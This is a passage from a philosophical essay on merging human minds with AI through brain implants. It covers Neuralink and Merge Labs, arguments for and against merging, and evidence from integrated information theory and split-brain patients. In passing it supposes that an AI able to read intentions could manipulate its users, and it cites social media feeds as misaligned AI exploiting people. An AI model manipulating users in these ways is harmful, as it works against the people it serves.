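Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has argued for merging for safety reasons. In a 2018 interview in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed those primates into small habitats, and that something similar might happen to us. He described Neuralink's long-term aspiration as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", and hoped it would stop anyone from monopolising intelligence. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) reports that he regarded medical uses as a stepping stone to that symbiosis.

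Musk thinks the main obstacle is how slowly people communicate. *Human–AI symbiosis*, a page on the unofficial site Muskwiki, quotes him as saying in 2024 that a person's output averages less than one bit per second over a day, while a machine might run at terabits per second. The site also quotes him as saying that, for a fast AI system, talking to a human would be "like talking to a tree". He wants Neuralink to help people communicate faster.

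In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argues that if two species both want to be dominant, they will fight, because only one can be. He therefore calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He says it could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot.

Put together, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems will think so much better and faster than unaided people that people will lose their influence over what happens.
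2. A high-bandwidth link between brains and AI systems would let people keep up.
3. People and AI systems with such a link would have the same interests, or nearly the same.
4. So people should merge with AI to protect themselves.

Some people who don't run implant companies also support the second premise. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to see how people will keep their grasp on the world without several new technologies, including a faster "fusion of man and machine".

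### What the companies are building

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024, eight years after an accident paralysed him from the neck down. Vance's LIFE cover story, *The Merge*, says Arbaugh hoped to plan a chess move and make it on his laptop by thought. Neuralink had 21 trial participants by January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* reports that Musk has promised high-volume production this year. In July the company released a video of a participant steering a powered wheelchair by intention alone. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) notes that Neuralink is still in clinical trials and has not yet supplied full evidence of safety and effectiveness.

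Musk hasn't dropped the larger aim of symbiosis between humans and AI. Testifying in his lawsuit over OpenAI in April 2026, he said it would make possible "an AI that is better for humanity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*. For now, Neuralink's patients use their implants to send commands to machines. This is valuable to someone who can't move their hands, but it doesn't help anyone think as fast as an AI system.

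Altman is a co-founder of a rival, Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. To avoid putting implants into brain tissue, the company is exploring ultrasound, which can reach much deeper than today's electrodes, together with proteins that would make neural activity easier to detect. Most of this technology doesn't yet exist in a form doctors could use, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Like its rivals, Merge Labs plans to begin with medical trials.

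Merge Labs' stated reasons are closer to Danaher and Petersen's than to Musk's, because they are about improving life and would make just as much sense if AI posed no threat. The company says on its hiring page that it wants to join biological and artificial intelligence to increase "human ability, agency, and experience". Another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that a device for doing this mattered as much as artificial general intelligence, because it would make the technology meaningful to us and widen our experience of the world.

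Merging may also come too late to protect people from superintelligence. Merge Labs thinks of its work "in decades rather than years", according to a statement quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Yet Altman writes in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity is already close to building digital superintelligence. If both are right, superintelligence will arrive long before people can merge with AI.

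AI might shorten the wait for high-bandwidth interfaces. Altman imagines a breakthrough in materials science one year and these interfaces the next, and OpenAI expects AI to speed up Merge Labs' research (*Investing in Merge Labs*, 2026). But then people would have to trust very capable AI systems to build the interfaces meant to protect them from such systems.

### Whether a link would align interests

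Altman wants humans and machines to be "one team" whose members care about each other's well-being. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) likens the result to the Borg, and considers mergers that would leave fewer and fewer human beings, in the extreme case only one. But a team has separate members, who can want the same result without any connection between their brains, as footballers can. Nor does communication guarantee shared goals, since two chess players who talk on the phone throughout a game are still trying to beat each other. Altman's team needs shared goals, and he doesn't explain how a link would produce them.

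Altman's own examples suggest that it might not. He thinks the merge has already begun, because phones direct what we do and social media feeds affect how we feel. He admits that he finds the algorithms very hard to resist, and that he was getting addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. In 2025 he called social media feeds an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. By his account, an early stage of the merge has already joined people to systems that work against their interests. A faster connection to the same feed would presumably be even harder to resist.

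OpenAI expects brain interfaces to use AI that can "interpret intent". A system that could read your intentions would be better at doing what you want, but it could also manipulate you more easily, as a con man can when he understands his victim.

Musk's word "symbiosis" suggests a better argument. Licklider's fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cooperate because neither can live without the other. AI systems might have a similar reason to cooperate with people if they needed us as much as we needed them. But Musk's own comparison with a tree suggests that a fast AI system would need very little from us. *We're not in the merge* (Hudson, 2017), a reply to Altman's essay, points out the same gap, since Altman's view assumes that the machines will want to bring us with them. Engineers could perhaps build systems that want this, but they would have to give the systems the right goals,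 which a wider channel wouldn't do.

Altman's 2025 plan treats solving the alignment problem as a separate job from merging and puts it first. He defines the job as reliably getting AI systems to act on what people collectively want over the long term. People would have much less need to merge for safety if that succeeded, but if it failed, merging would connect their brains to the systems they had reason to fear.

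The safety argument still has another version, which applies if alignment succeeds only in part. A person who could follow an AI system's work closely might notice when it was going wrong and stop it. This version treats the link as a means of supervision, so its defenders don't have to claim that the link aligns anyone's interests, but they still need people to be fast enough to supervise.

Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, predicts that the technology elite would merge and leave everyone else behind. If that happened, the people left out would be in the position of the primates in Musk's story, and the merged would be in the position of the humans. Musk talks of democratising intelligence, and Merge Labs promises a device that anyone could use. Both respond to this worry, but so far they are only intentions.

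### What it would mean to keep up

Even a perfect link would join a slow thinker to a fast one. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines, said in an interview with Qualcomm (2012) that the non-biological part of us would be a billion times greater than the biological part. If we take that as a ratio of thinking done, the biological part would contribute the equivalent of one second in about thirty-two years.

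The person in such a union would keep up with AI in the sense that the whole she belongs to would think as well as any AI system. But this would not give her a say in what the whole does, just as being on an aeroplane does not give a passenger a say in where it goes.

She might instead keep up by choosing the goals and leaving the machine to work out how to reach them. A small part can control a much larger one, as a rudder does a ship, so the ratio alone doesn't show that she has lost control. This is the best reply to the worry about speed, but it works only if the rest of the system reliably does what she chooses. Ensuring that it does is the alignment problem, which the link was supposed to help with.

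Steering also takes time. Suppose a project needs a hundred hours of work, including one hour of decisions that the engineer must think through herself. If the machine does the other ninety-nine hours' work in an instant, the project still takes an hour. A wider channel could reduce the time she spends reading and typing, but not the time she spends thinking. A rival AI system working without an engineer might finish in seconds. To compete, she would have to make fewer decisions, and each one she gave up would make her more like the passenger.

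Kurzweil would probably say that the machine is part of the person, so she gets faster as it does. This would be easier to accept if the machine replaced only a small ability, as Diva's chip does. When the machine does nearly all the thinking, we need a reason to say that it has become part of her, since she may instead have become a tiny part of it. A very fast mind that remembered her life but ignored what she wanted would have survived the arrival of AI, but it would be hard to say that the merger had protected her.

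## The case for remaining separate minds

People can get much of what they hope to get from merging, such as better answers and closer relationships, to some degree by cooperating. Defenders of separate minds think people should settle for cooperation, even if merging turns out to be possible. They have moral reasons, as well as practical ones about how well groups judge and bargain.

### Whose loss and whose gain

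Suppose the engineer from the footbridge has a miserable month studying for an exam and gets a better job as a result. If the month lowers her welfare by 10 units and the job raises it by 15, she ends up 5 units better off. Now suppose her colleague has the miserable month instead, because he covers her shifts while she studies, and she gets the job. Total welfare still rises by 5, but he is 10 units worse off, and her gain does not compensate him.

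Philosophers call the fact behind this difference the separateness of persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that many people think maximising welfare within one life affects only one person, whereas maximising it across lives wrongly ignores that people are distinct. John Rawls turned this into an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total welfare. According to *Practical Identity and Practical Principles*, he argued in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarians treat people as a single "metasubject", applying to a whole society a way of reasoning that suits one person, who can accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

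A narrow hivemind would have a single subject. If the engineer and her colleague had become one, that subject would have both the miserable month and the new job, and the trade would be no more unfair than one person accepting dental work for her own later benefit. Rawls's principle would not apply within that mind. The principle therefore gives no one a reason to stay separate, because it only covers how to treat people when there are several of them.

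The principle does apply to the decision to merge, because there are still several people at that point. Each of them could lose something, and on many views none of them will be the subject who benefits. Someone who says the hivemind's happiness will make up for its members' losses makes the mistake Rawls attributed to utilitarians.

It also applies to any group whose members act as one but have separate feelings. A company with human and AI members might have a single plan and treat an employee's tiredness as a minor downside of carrying it out. But the employee, not the company, feels tired, and giving someone else a bonus doesn't relieve that. High rational unity makes this easy to overlook because it's tempting to treat a group that plans like one person as one person.

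Parfit hoped that giving up belief in a deep, separate self would weaken Rawls's objection and lead us to care about total welfare and mind less who gets it. Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, argues that it shouldn't. One reason to agree with him is that many of Parfit's cases concern one person at different times. However loosely the colleague is connected to the man he will be in twenty years, he is the one living through his bad month, not the engineer. Parfit's view might even extend Rawls's principle to parts of a single life. If a child is only loosely connected to the adult she will become, it may be unfair to make her childhood miserable for the adult's benefit.

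### One body and one plan

Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, defends individual persons against Parfit without claiming that any deep fact underlies them. She argues that you are one person right now, even while you read, tap your foot and feel thirsty, because you have to act and have only one body to act with. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, neither half would get anything done until they agreed.

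You also have to make your choices from a single standpoint. When you deliberate, you think of yourself as something over and above your desires that picks one for a reason, rather than waiting to see which is strongest. Most of what people care about, such as a career or a friendship, takes years, so you have to think of the person who will carry on with it as yourself.

Korsgaard accepts that groups can become agents in much the same way, and says "there are agents of different sizes in the world". People who share a territory become a state when they adopt a way to settle conflicts and make decisions together. But she thinks the need for unity is even more pressing within a single body, which is why the body is "as things stand" the basic kind of agent.

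Tim Christie, whose work Danaher and Petersen discuss, gives a biological version of the argument. Each human is a separate living organism, and humans don't form a superorganism as bees in a hive do. Christie thinks that our moral practices developed around this fact and that it rightly limits them. He imagines a society like the Borg, whose members share experience, and asks which of our norms would survive there. He concludes that so many would have to change that the result is hard to picture.

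Among other replies, Danaher and Petersen point out that some people don't seem tied to individualism at all. The philosopher Galen Strawson, for example, says he experiences himself as a succession of short-lived selves. Even if true, this is weak evidence against Korsgaard, because her argument is about action. However Strawson experiences himself, he has only one body to act with, and he has carried out projects as long as writing several books.

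A better reply is that both arguments depend on present technology, as Korsgaard and Christie admit. If a device could join bodies, or remove the practical need for each body to have its own plan, the body might stop being the basic unit. Korsgaard says this possibility is "neither here nor there", because people still have to act and live with the technology they have.

Korsgaard's view is compatible with Danaher and Petersen's because they are answering different questions. Korsgaard explains why nobody today can stop being an individual just by accepting Parfit's arguments. Danaher and Petersen ask whether people should build a device that would change that, and an argument about what is necessary without the device can't settle the question. On Korsgaard's account, a successful hivemind would need a single standpoint from which to choose.

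Her argument does suggest that a hivemind with many bodies would find it hard to get rid of individuals. Suppose the engineer and her colleague share all their thoughts, and the link fails while each of them is crossing a different road. Each body then needs some way to decide how to get out of the traffic. A reflex might be enough for a few seconds, like the one that pulls your hand off a hot pan. But if the link could fail for a week, each would need to be able to manage a life on its own, and then it's doubtful that the two people had ever dissolved into a single mind.

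The argument is harder to apply to AI systems. A language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and it has no single body that forces it to settle on one plan. If Korsgaard is right about why people are unified, we shouldn't assume that an AI system joining a collective would be one member in the way a person is.

Danaher and Petersen also suggest that we could think of a hivemind as a larger individual, so that many of the things we value about individuals would pass to it. Some might, since a hivemind could be brave or free from outside control. But a country can win independence without its citizens becoming freer, and similarly, a hivemind's freedom is not a substitute for the freedom its members had.

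### Things that take two

Danaher returned to the subject in *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021), a published debate with the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argued against merging. Opponents of merging can point out that goods other than intimacy also seem to require two people. You can't give yourself a present by moving a coin from your left hand to your right. Forgiving someone, keeping a promise to them and being persuaded by their argument all need a second person too, so a complete merger would end them among its members. The merged mind might still have them with any outsiders who remained.

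Incomplete mergers have different problems. *When Two Become One* (2024), which considers pairs of people ranging from loosely connected to fully merged, lists psychological domination and the loss of mental privacy among the possible harms. If one partner's desires are usually stronger, for example, a joint mind may end up wanting roughly what that partner already wanted. In an ordinary relationship, the other partner can at least spend time alone and work out what they think.

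Privacy also matters because people often need time alone with an opinion before they can defend it. If the others at the footbridge could read the colleague's mind, they would know at once what he thought of the strain gauge, and he would know that they disagreed. He might drop the idea before he had worked out whether it was any good, and the group could lose something useful.

### A hundred and one votes

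A calculation that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, shows how much a group could lose. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with one right answer and one wrong answer. Each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, so one person's error makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are right, and the chance of that is

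$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\,(0.6)^k\,(0.4)^{101-k} \approx 0.98.$$

If 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is almost always right, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. The group would be right only 60 per cent of the time if everyone copied a single source with that accuracy, since they would all make the same mistakes.

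The group can lose most of the benefit even if only some of the voters copy the source and the rest still judge for themselves.

| Voters who copy the source | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 21 | 71% |
| 41 | 60% |
| 101 | 60% |

Once 41 of 101 voters copy the same source, the other 60 have almost no effect on the result. When the source is wrong, at least 51 of those 60 would have to be right to outvote the copiers, and this almost never happens.

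Copying a more accurate source can make a group less accurate, even though it improves each member's judgement. Suppose an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time. Any voter who wants to be right should copy it, since a voter alone is right only 60 per cent of the time. But if they all do, the group's accuracy falls from 98 per cent to 90. Copying by everyone would help the group only if the system were right more than 98 per cent of the time.

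The model depends on three assumptions. The first is that people are more often right than wrong. If each voter were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 2 per cent of the time, and copying almost any one voter would be better than following the majority. The second is that voters are completely independent. People who went to the same schools and read the same news make some of the same mistakes, so no real group of 101 would reach 98 per cent. How much shared AI systems add to this problem would have to be measured. The third is that the question has a right answer. A town choosing between a library and a swimming pool may only be deciding which it would prefer.

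The voters also never tell each other anything, which is a more serious omission if we want to know whether to merge. At the footbridge, the assistant's finding was little use without the colleague's memory of the street-sweeper, and a vote might have missed the cause of the alarms altogether. A group that pools its evidence can do better than one that only counts votes, and a hivemind would presumably be very good at pooling.

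The calculation counts against copying, which isn't the same as merging. A single mind can keep some of its judgments independent, as you do when you check a sum by redoing it instead of rereading it. But the more rational unity agents have, the more likely they are to share their mistakes. It may be best for people to reach their own views first and then exchange reasons, which separate people can already do, though they don't always do it.

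### AI systems for people who disagree

Defenders of separate minds also need an account of how people with different values could live alongside powerful AI systems. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) begins its account by rejecting a plan that resembles Rawls's metasubject, in which developers would build one very powerful AI system to work out what everybody prefers, combine those preferences into a single ranking and act on it.

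They doubt that all our preferences fit on one scale. Your severe illness clearly matters more than my dislike of wearing a mask, but many comparisons between people are not that easy. Planning for all of humanity would also take an impossible amount of computation. They think no developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial, so people would be more likely to live under its creators' values.

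Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many AI systems, each of which follows standards suited to its job. The people a system affects would negotiate its standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should help its user without harming anyone else. When the user faces a hard choice between very different options, the assistant should help her understand them without pretending to know which is best. Majorities wouldn't always get their way. If most users would enjoy a system that reproduced copyrighted stories, the copyright holders might still have a veto.

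This is closer to current practice than it sounds. When companies train a chatbot, they ask people to compare its answers, and researchers often describe the result as alignment with human preferences. But the companies usually ask raters which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which one they would personally enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that this training already teaches a standard for the role of assistant. *Positive Alignment* (2026) builds on their account and proposes that developers justify each model's standards through fair public deliberation, including about which abilities a model should cultivate in its users.

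In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that much work on AI safety assumes rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can drop without contradiction to get a different geometry. If we drop the assumption of convergence, we no longer have reason to treat disagreement as a mistake that better reasoning will remove, and we have to work out how to live with it.

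People already have tools for this, including courts, legislatures, traffic laws and ordinary manners. Two politicians with opposed values can pass a law together because both follow the rules of the chamber. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems to fit into arrangements like these, and propose four principles for designing them:

1. An AI system should know enough about its setting to tell what is appropriate there. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in technical support.
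2. Communities should be able to shape the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
3. Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
4. Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over the systems, so that no single body decides everything.

Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that the first principle has a drawback. An AI system needs a lot of personal information to understand its setting, so people who stay separate to protect their privacy might still lose some of it. The researchers suggest technical protections, such as processing the data on the user's own device.

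Leibo and colleagues also say that they don't assume convergence on any kind of question, including those we would normally call factual. That goes too far for anyone persuaded by the 101 voters, who do better than chance only if there is a correct answer. But they also accept that better information can resolve some disagreements, and for practical purposes that is enough. The bridge alarm has a cause, and separate judgments will help people find it. People may never agree on whether the town should spend its money on the bridge or on a homeless shelter, so the town needs a procedure for deciding.

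Some readers will suspect that this is relativism, the view that no community's norms are better than any other's. Leibo and colleagues deny it, arguing that we can rigorously study which ways of managing conflict work. This is only a partial answer, because an unjust arrangement, such as a caste system, can keep the peace for centuries. Leibo and colleagues themselves list coercion, along with legitimacy, self-interest and habit, among the things that make a society stable.

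### Bad bargains

Separate parties have to bargain, and they may bargain badly. Suppose two AI companies can each spend £3 million on a safety test whose results would be worth £2 million to each of them. If both run a test, each gets £4 million worth of information and comes out £1 million ahead. But whatever the other does, each company is £1 million better off not running its own test, so neither runs one and neither gains anything. If the companies were a single agent, it would run both tests, because each costs £3 million and produces results worth £4 million in total.

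This is a real advantage of high rational unity. Leibo and colleagues describe the problem it would solve: each party is tempted to let the others pay for safety, and a joint effort may never start if everyone waits to see who else will join. But the companies don't need to merge. If they agree to a £2 million fine for anyone who skips the test, each does better by running it. Someone must have the power to collect the fine, though, and between rival states there may be nobody who does.

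They may also bargain unequally. Suppose a large company and a small town can produce £100 million of value together by letting the company's AI system run the town's services. If the talks fail, the company can make £60 million elsewhere and the town gets nothing. A deal would add £40 million to what they could get separately. If they split that equally, the company ends up with £80 million and the town with £20 million. Both do better than they would without a deal, but the town's share is small because it would get nothing if the talks failed.

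Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that some AI operators might exploit other people, or that disagreements might end in destructive conflict. They say that mutual benefit may not be enough, and that an agreement also needs a fair starting position or terms that nobody could reasonably reject. They suggest that where people can't reach an agreement, AI systems could follow the norms those people would have agreed to. But somebody has to work out what those norms are, and the company will probably have more say in that than the town. They recognize that fairness depends on democratic institutions that don't fully exist yet, but the people who need such institutions to protect them from the powerful may be too weak to create them.

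Merging would not remove this inequality, because the town and the company would first have to agree on how much weight the new mind should give each side's goals. The company could walk away from those talks as easily as from any others, and it might insist that its own goals count for four-fifths. A town that signs a bad contract can try to renegotiate it when it finds another supplier or a better lawyer, but if it had joined a narrow hivemind, no separate party would remain to reopen the talks.

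## How much connection would make two minds one

Texting each other all day wouldn't make the engineer and her colleague one mind, but surgically connecting their brains as densely as the two halves of a single brain might well do so. *Coalescing Minds* (2012) describes such surgery as a split-brain operation in reverse. Somewhere between the texting and the surgery, coupling would turn into merger, and we need a test to find that point. Successful teamwork is not a good enough test, because the three monkeys steered a marker together without knowing about each other. Two theories of consciousness suggest better tests, and we can try them on some evidence from people with divided or joined brains.

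### Integrated information theory

In integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi starts from experience and asks what a physical system must be like to have it. Experience is unified, so he looks for systems whose parts affect one another so much that you can't divide the system without losing something. A number called Φ (phi) measures how much you would lose. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the current version, claims that its rules could in principle show whether any system is conscious, how conscious it is and in what way.

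List explains Φ with a simplified version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't accept the theory. Divide a system into two parts, $A$ and $B$. Keep the present state of $A$ fixed, set $B$ at random, and see how uncertain the next state of $A$ becomes:

$$EI(B \to A) = H(Y_A \mid X_A).$$

Here $X_A$ is the present state of $A$, $Y_A$ is its next state, and $H$ is the uncertainty in bits. If $B$ has no effect on $A$, the result is zero. Then do the same in the other direction, add the two results, and look for the division that gives the smallest total:

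$$\Phi = \min_{A,\,B}\,\big[EI(A \to B) + EI(B \to A)\big].$$

The full version also corrects for lopsided divisions, since otherwise one nearly isolated part could settle the answer for the whole system.

Suppose a system has two switches, and each flips every second whatever the other does. Randomising one has no effect on the other, so Φ is 0. If each switch instead copies the other's last position, randomising either one makes the other's next position equally likely to be on or off. That is one bit of information in each direction, so Φ is 2.

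Nobody can do this calculation for a brain. It needs a complete wiring diagram, and even a system of 100 switches can be divided in two in about $6 \times 10^{29}$ ways. But the theory fits some facts about brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but doesn't seem to produce experience, and its organisation probably gives it a much lower Φ. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of someone who is awake, it sets off complex activity over a wide area. As consciousness fades, the response either stays local or becomes much more uniform.

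### One link too many

The theory also has an exclusion rule. When systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Your whole brain has some integration, but your cortex has more, so your experience belongs to your cortex, and the brain as a whole has none of its own.

Now apply the rule to the engineer, $E$, and her colleague, $C$, after someone has linked their brains. One way to divide the pair is at the link, so the pair's Φ can't be greater than the influence that crosses it:

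$$\Phi_{\text{pair}} \le EI(E \to C) + EI(C \to E).$$

Suppose her brain scores 10 and his scores 9. If the link carries 3, the pair scores at most 3, and they remain two conscious people. If engineers widen the link until the pair scores 11, the pair as a whole is conscious, and neither person is conscious individually.

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who works with Tononi, accepts this consequence. In a conversation with the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor that Mind Matters (2025) transcribed, he imagines joining their brains fibre by fibre. At first he would still be Christof, but he would also see what Egnor was seeing, as he might with augmented reality. Past a certain number of fibres, both men's minds would abruptly disappear, and a single new mind with four hemispheres and two mouths would replace them.

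If Koch is right, Danaher and Petersen are wrong to think that there's no sharp line between a broad and a narrow hivemind, at least where experience is concerned. Under the exclusion rule, two overlapping systems can't both be conscious, so two people can't share one experience, and nothing can fall in the middle of Danaher and Petersen's phenomenal axis. Before the threshold, Koch would have an experience very like Egnor's, and after it Koch would no longer exist as a separate mind. Fitz conjectures instead that a collective self needs a limit on what its members can tell one another.

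The sudden change would be very hard to observe. The last fibre before the threshold carries no more than the one before it, so the two bodies would behave almost exactly as they had a moment earlier. They would keep talking, and the new mind would have both people's memories and could sincerely report that nothing had happened. We would have to trust the theory about when the minds merged, because behaviour and reports would give us little way to check it.

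### Whether any existing group passes

List uses the theory to argue that firms, courts and states have little or no experience. Most large organisations consist of departments that depend on themselves more than on one another. A small central body such as a board would keep much of its order even if some of its members were replaced by something random, because the others would adjust. Most of the thinking in any group happens inside people's heads, as Chalmers had suggested about the United States. Each of these features makes a group easier to divide without losing much, so its Φ should be low, well below a mouse's. Schwitzgebel had taken the same theory to support the idea that the United States is conscious, but List thinks he was relying on a looser, everyday idea of integration.

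List needs only the claim that a high Φ is necessary for much consciousness. The claim that it is sufficient would be harder to defend, because Aaronson has described a possible system that would have a very high Φ but do nothing except a difficult, mechanical calculation, and few people would think it felt anything.

Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, replies that List has picked groups that are easy to take apart. In doubles tennis, each player has to watch the ball and know that her partner is watching it too. If a random process replaced one player, the other would have to play quite differently, if only to cover the whole court. Long-term couples often divide up what they remember, so neither could recall it all alone. Kramer also thinks we should count the information that matters to the group's task. A human resources department may ignore the press office from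 day to day, but a decision by the whole company can draw on both.

These examples show that some groups are more integrated than a bureaucracy, but List never claimed that their Φ was zero. Tennis partners still exchange only glances and shouts, far less than passes between the parts of each player's brain. Kramer's idea of task-relevant information also changes the measure, because Φ depends on how a system's parts physically affect each other, regardless of the system's task.

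Kramer's case against the exclusion rule is stronger. Tononi and Koch defend the rule by saying that every experience is definite, with exactly the content it has and no more. But everyone at a concert can have a definite experience of it at the same time, so the members' definite experiences don't stop the group from having one too. Kramer supports this with a group whose members each know only their own age, and suggests that the group could be aware of the most common age. That age is a fact about the group, but the group doesn't seem able to know it unless a person or procedure has collected the answers. This is a problem only for the example, because the point about definiteness doesn't depend on it.

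Without exclusion, a very strong link might still create a joint mind, but it would be a third mind alongside the engineer's and her colleague's. So the theory's most alarming prediction depends on exclusion, its least well-supported rule. Exclusion is also much stricter than Kammerer's principle, which allows some conscious wholes to have conscious parts.

Kramer also guesses at what a group's experience would be like. It would probably come and go with the group's work, so a company would be "asleep" when its staff went home. A platoon might see and hear through its soldiers, because they report what they see and hear, but it probably wouldn't feel the boots on their feet. Since people communicate slowly and make mistakes, the platoon's experience could be poorer than a soldier's in some ways, even if it took in more of the battlefield.

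### Global workspace theory

In the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, a brain has a shared workspace that its other systems can read. By this theory, whether two people had merged would depend on whether they had one workspace or two. How densely their brains were connected would matter only because a shared workspace might need many connections.

A workspace can hold only a little at a time, which suggests a way to test whether two linked brains share one, though nobody seems to have tried it. The engineer would multiply two large numbers in her head while her colleague counted backwards in sevens. Two people with separate workspaces can easily do this, but if they shared one, the tasks should interfere with each other, as they do when one person tries both. A fast link between two separate workspaces could pass answers back and forth without causing this interference.

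Group consciousness is easier to achieve under this theory. List says that a group would qualify if it had a workspace that combined and redistributed information in the right way, and a well-run newsroom may come close. He doubts that such a workspace would be enough for experience. Chalmers made the same complaint about brains, arguing that the theory explains why information in the workspace is available to the rest of the system but not why anyone experiences it. Dehaene and Naccache would answer that once this availability is explained, nothing about experience is left to explain.

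As De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain*, both theories imply that the halves of a brain would become separate conscious agents if they lost most of their communication. Surgeons have cut that communication in real people.

### Cutting one brain in two

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the left and right halves of the brain. Each half mainly processes the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually controls speech. Researchers can therefore show something to one half and test how the other responds.

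In the classic experiments, a split-brain patient who sees a word on the left says that he saw nothing, but his left hand picks out the matching object. If "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right, he says "dog" and his left hand draws a fire. Neither half of his brain combines the words into "hot dog". When researchers asked each half of one boy's brain what he wanted to be, the right half chose racing driver and the left chose draughtsman. Many people concluded that such patients have two minds.

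Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in *Split brain* (2017). They tested two patients at length and confirmed that neither could compare an object on the left with one on the right. But the patients could report, with either hand or in words, that something had appeared anywhere they could see. They also did much better than chance at saying where and what it was. Pinto and colleagues concluded that each patient had divided perception but was still a single conscious agent. If so, a person's experience can be unified without much communication between the halves of the cortex, which is a problem for both theories.

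Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) offer another explanation, which they call cross-cueing. One half of the brain might learn what the other has seen from something as small as an eye movement, just as bridge partners can cheat by scratching an ear. One patient, Joe, did something similar openly. When a digit appeared on his left, his speaking half guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until the guess was right. That looks like two agents playing a game, though Joe may have been one person who knew the number and couldn't find the word.

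De Haan and colleagues include researchers from both sides of this dispute, and they agreed that the evidence couldn't show whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two. Connections deeper in the brain survive the surgery and may carry some information across. Each half also has some control over the arm on its own side. Outside the laboratory, the patients mostly behave like anyone else, and they say they feel unchanged. De Haan and colleagues also allow that the answer may lie somewhere between one and two.

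*Visual integration across fixation*, a follow-up with one patient, found that he didn't automatically combine what appeared on his left and right but could sometimes do so deliberately. The researchers took this as support for a single mind with divided unconscious processing. More recently, Michael Miller's team gave some German patients a version of Pinto's task and tracked their eyes. They found no sign of unified control, according to the abstracts in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). The abstract gives no trial counts for this task, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is.

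### A centimetre of fibres

One of the German patients, BT, gives better evidence about how much connection is enough. Miller told UC Santa Barbara that BT's surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. This left about a centimetre of fibres at the back.

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared BT with three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. BT's remaining fibres normally deal with vision, so the researchers expected him to be able to compare things he saw but to fail tests of touch. In one touch test, an experimenter touched a finger on one hand of a blindfolded patient, who had to show the matching place on the other hand.

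| Patient | Corpus callosum | Right on the same hand | Right on the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT passed every other test too. But TJ insisted that she felt nothing when the researchers put an object in her left hand, although she could accurately locate a touch on that hand if she answered with the same hand. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a companion study by Santander and colleagues, found through brain imaging that the two halves of BT's brain still worked as one network.

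The difference is striking, but the evidence comes from one man and a few bedside tests. BT had nearly six years to recover from his operation before the researchers first tested him, while the other three had between six months and about three years, so time may explain part of the difference. Another patient, JKN, seems to have kept a smaller remnant and did have some of the usual problems. Bekir and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold above which the brain can reorganise itself around the remaining fibres.

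Koch thinks these patients support integrated information theory. On this theory, as a surgeon cuts through the fibres, there should be a moment when the whole cortex's Φ drops below that of its halves and one mind becomes two. BT would still be above that point, and the patients with complete cuts would be below it. The results fit, but they would also fit any theory on which information has to cross between the hemispheres before a person can use it. The tests covered only what the patients could do, and nobody measured Φ. Nobody tested BT just after his surgery either, when he might have had the same problems as the others.

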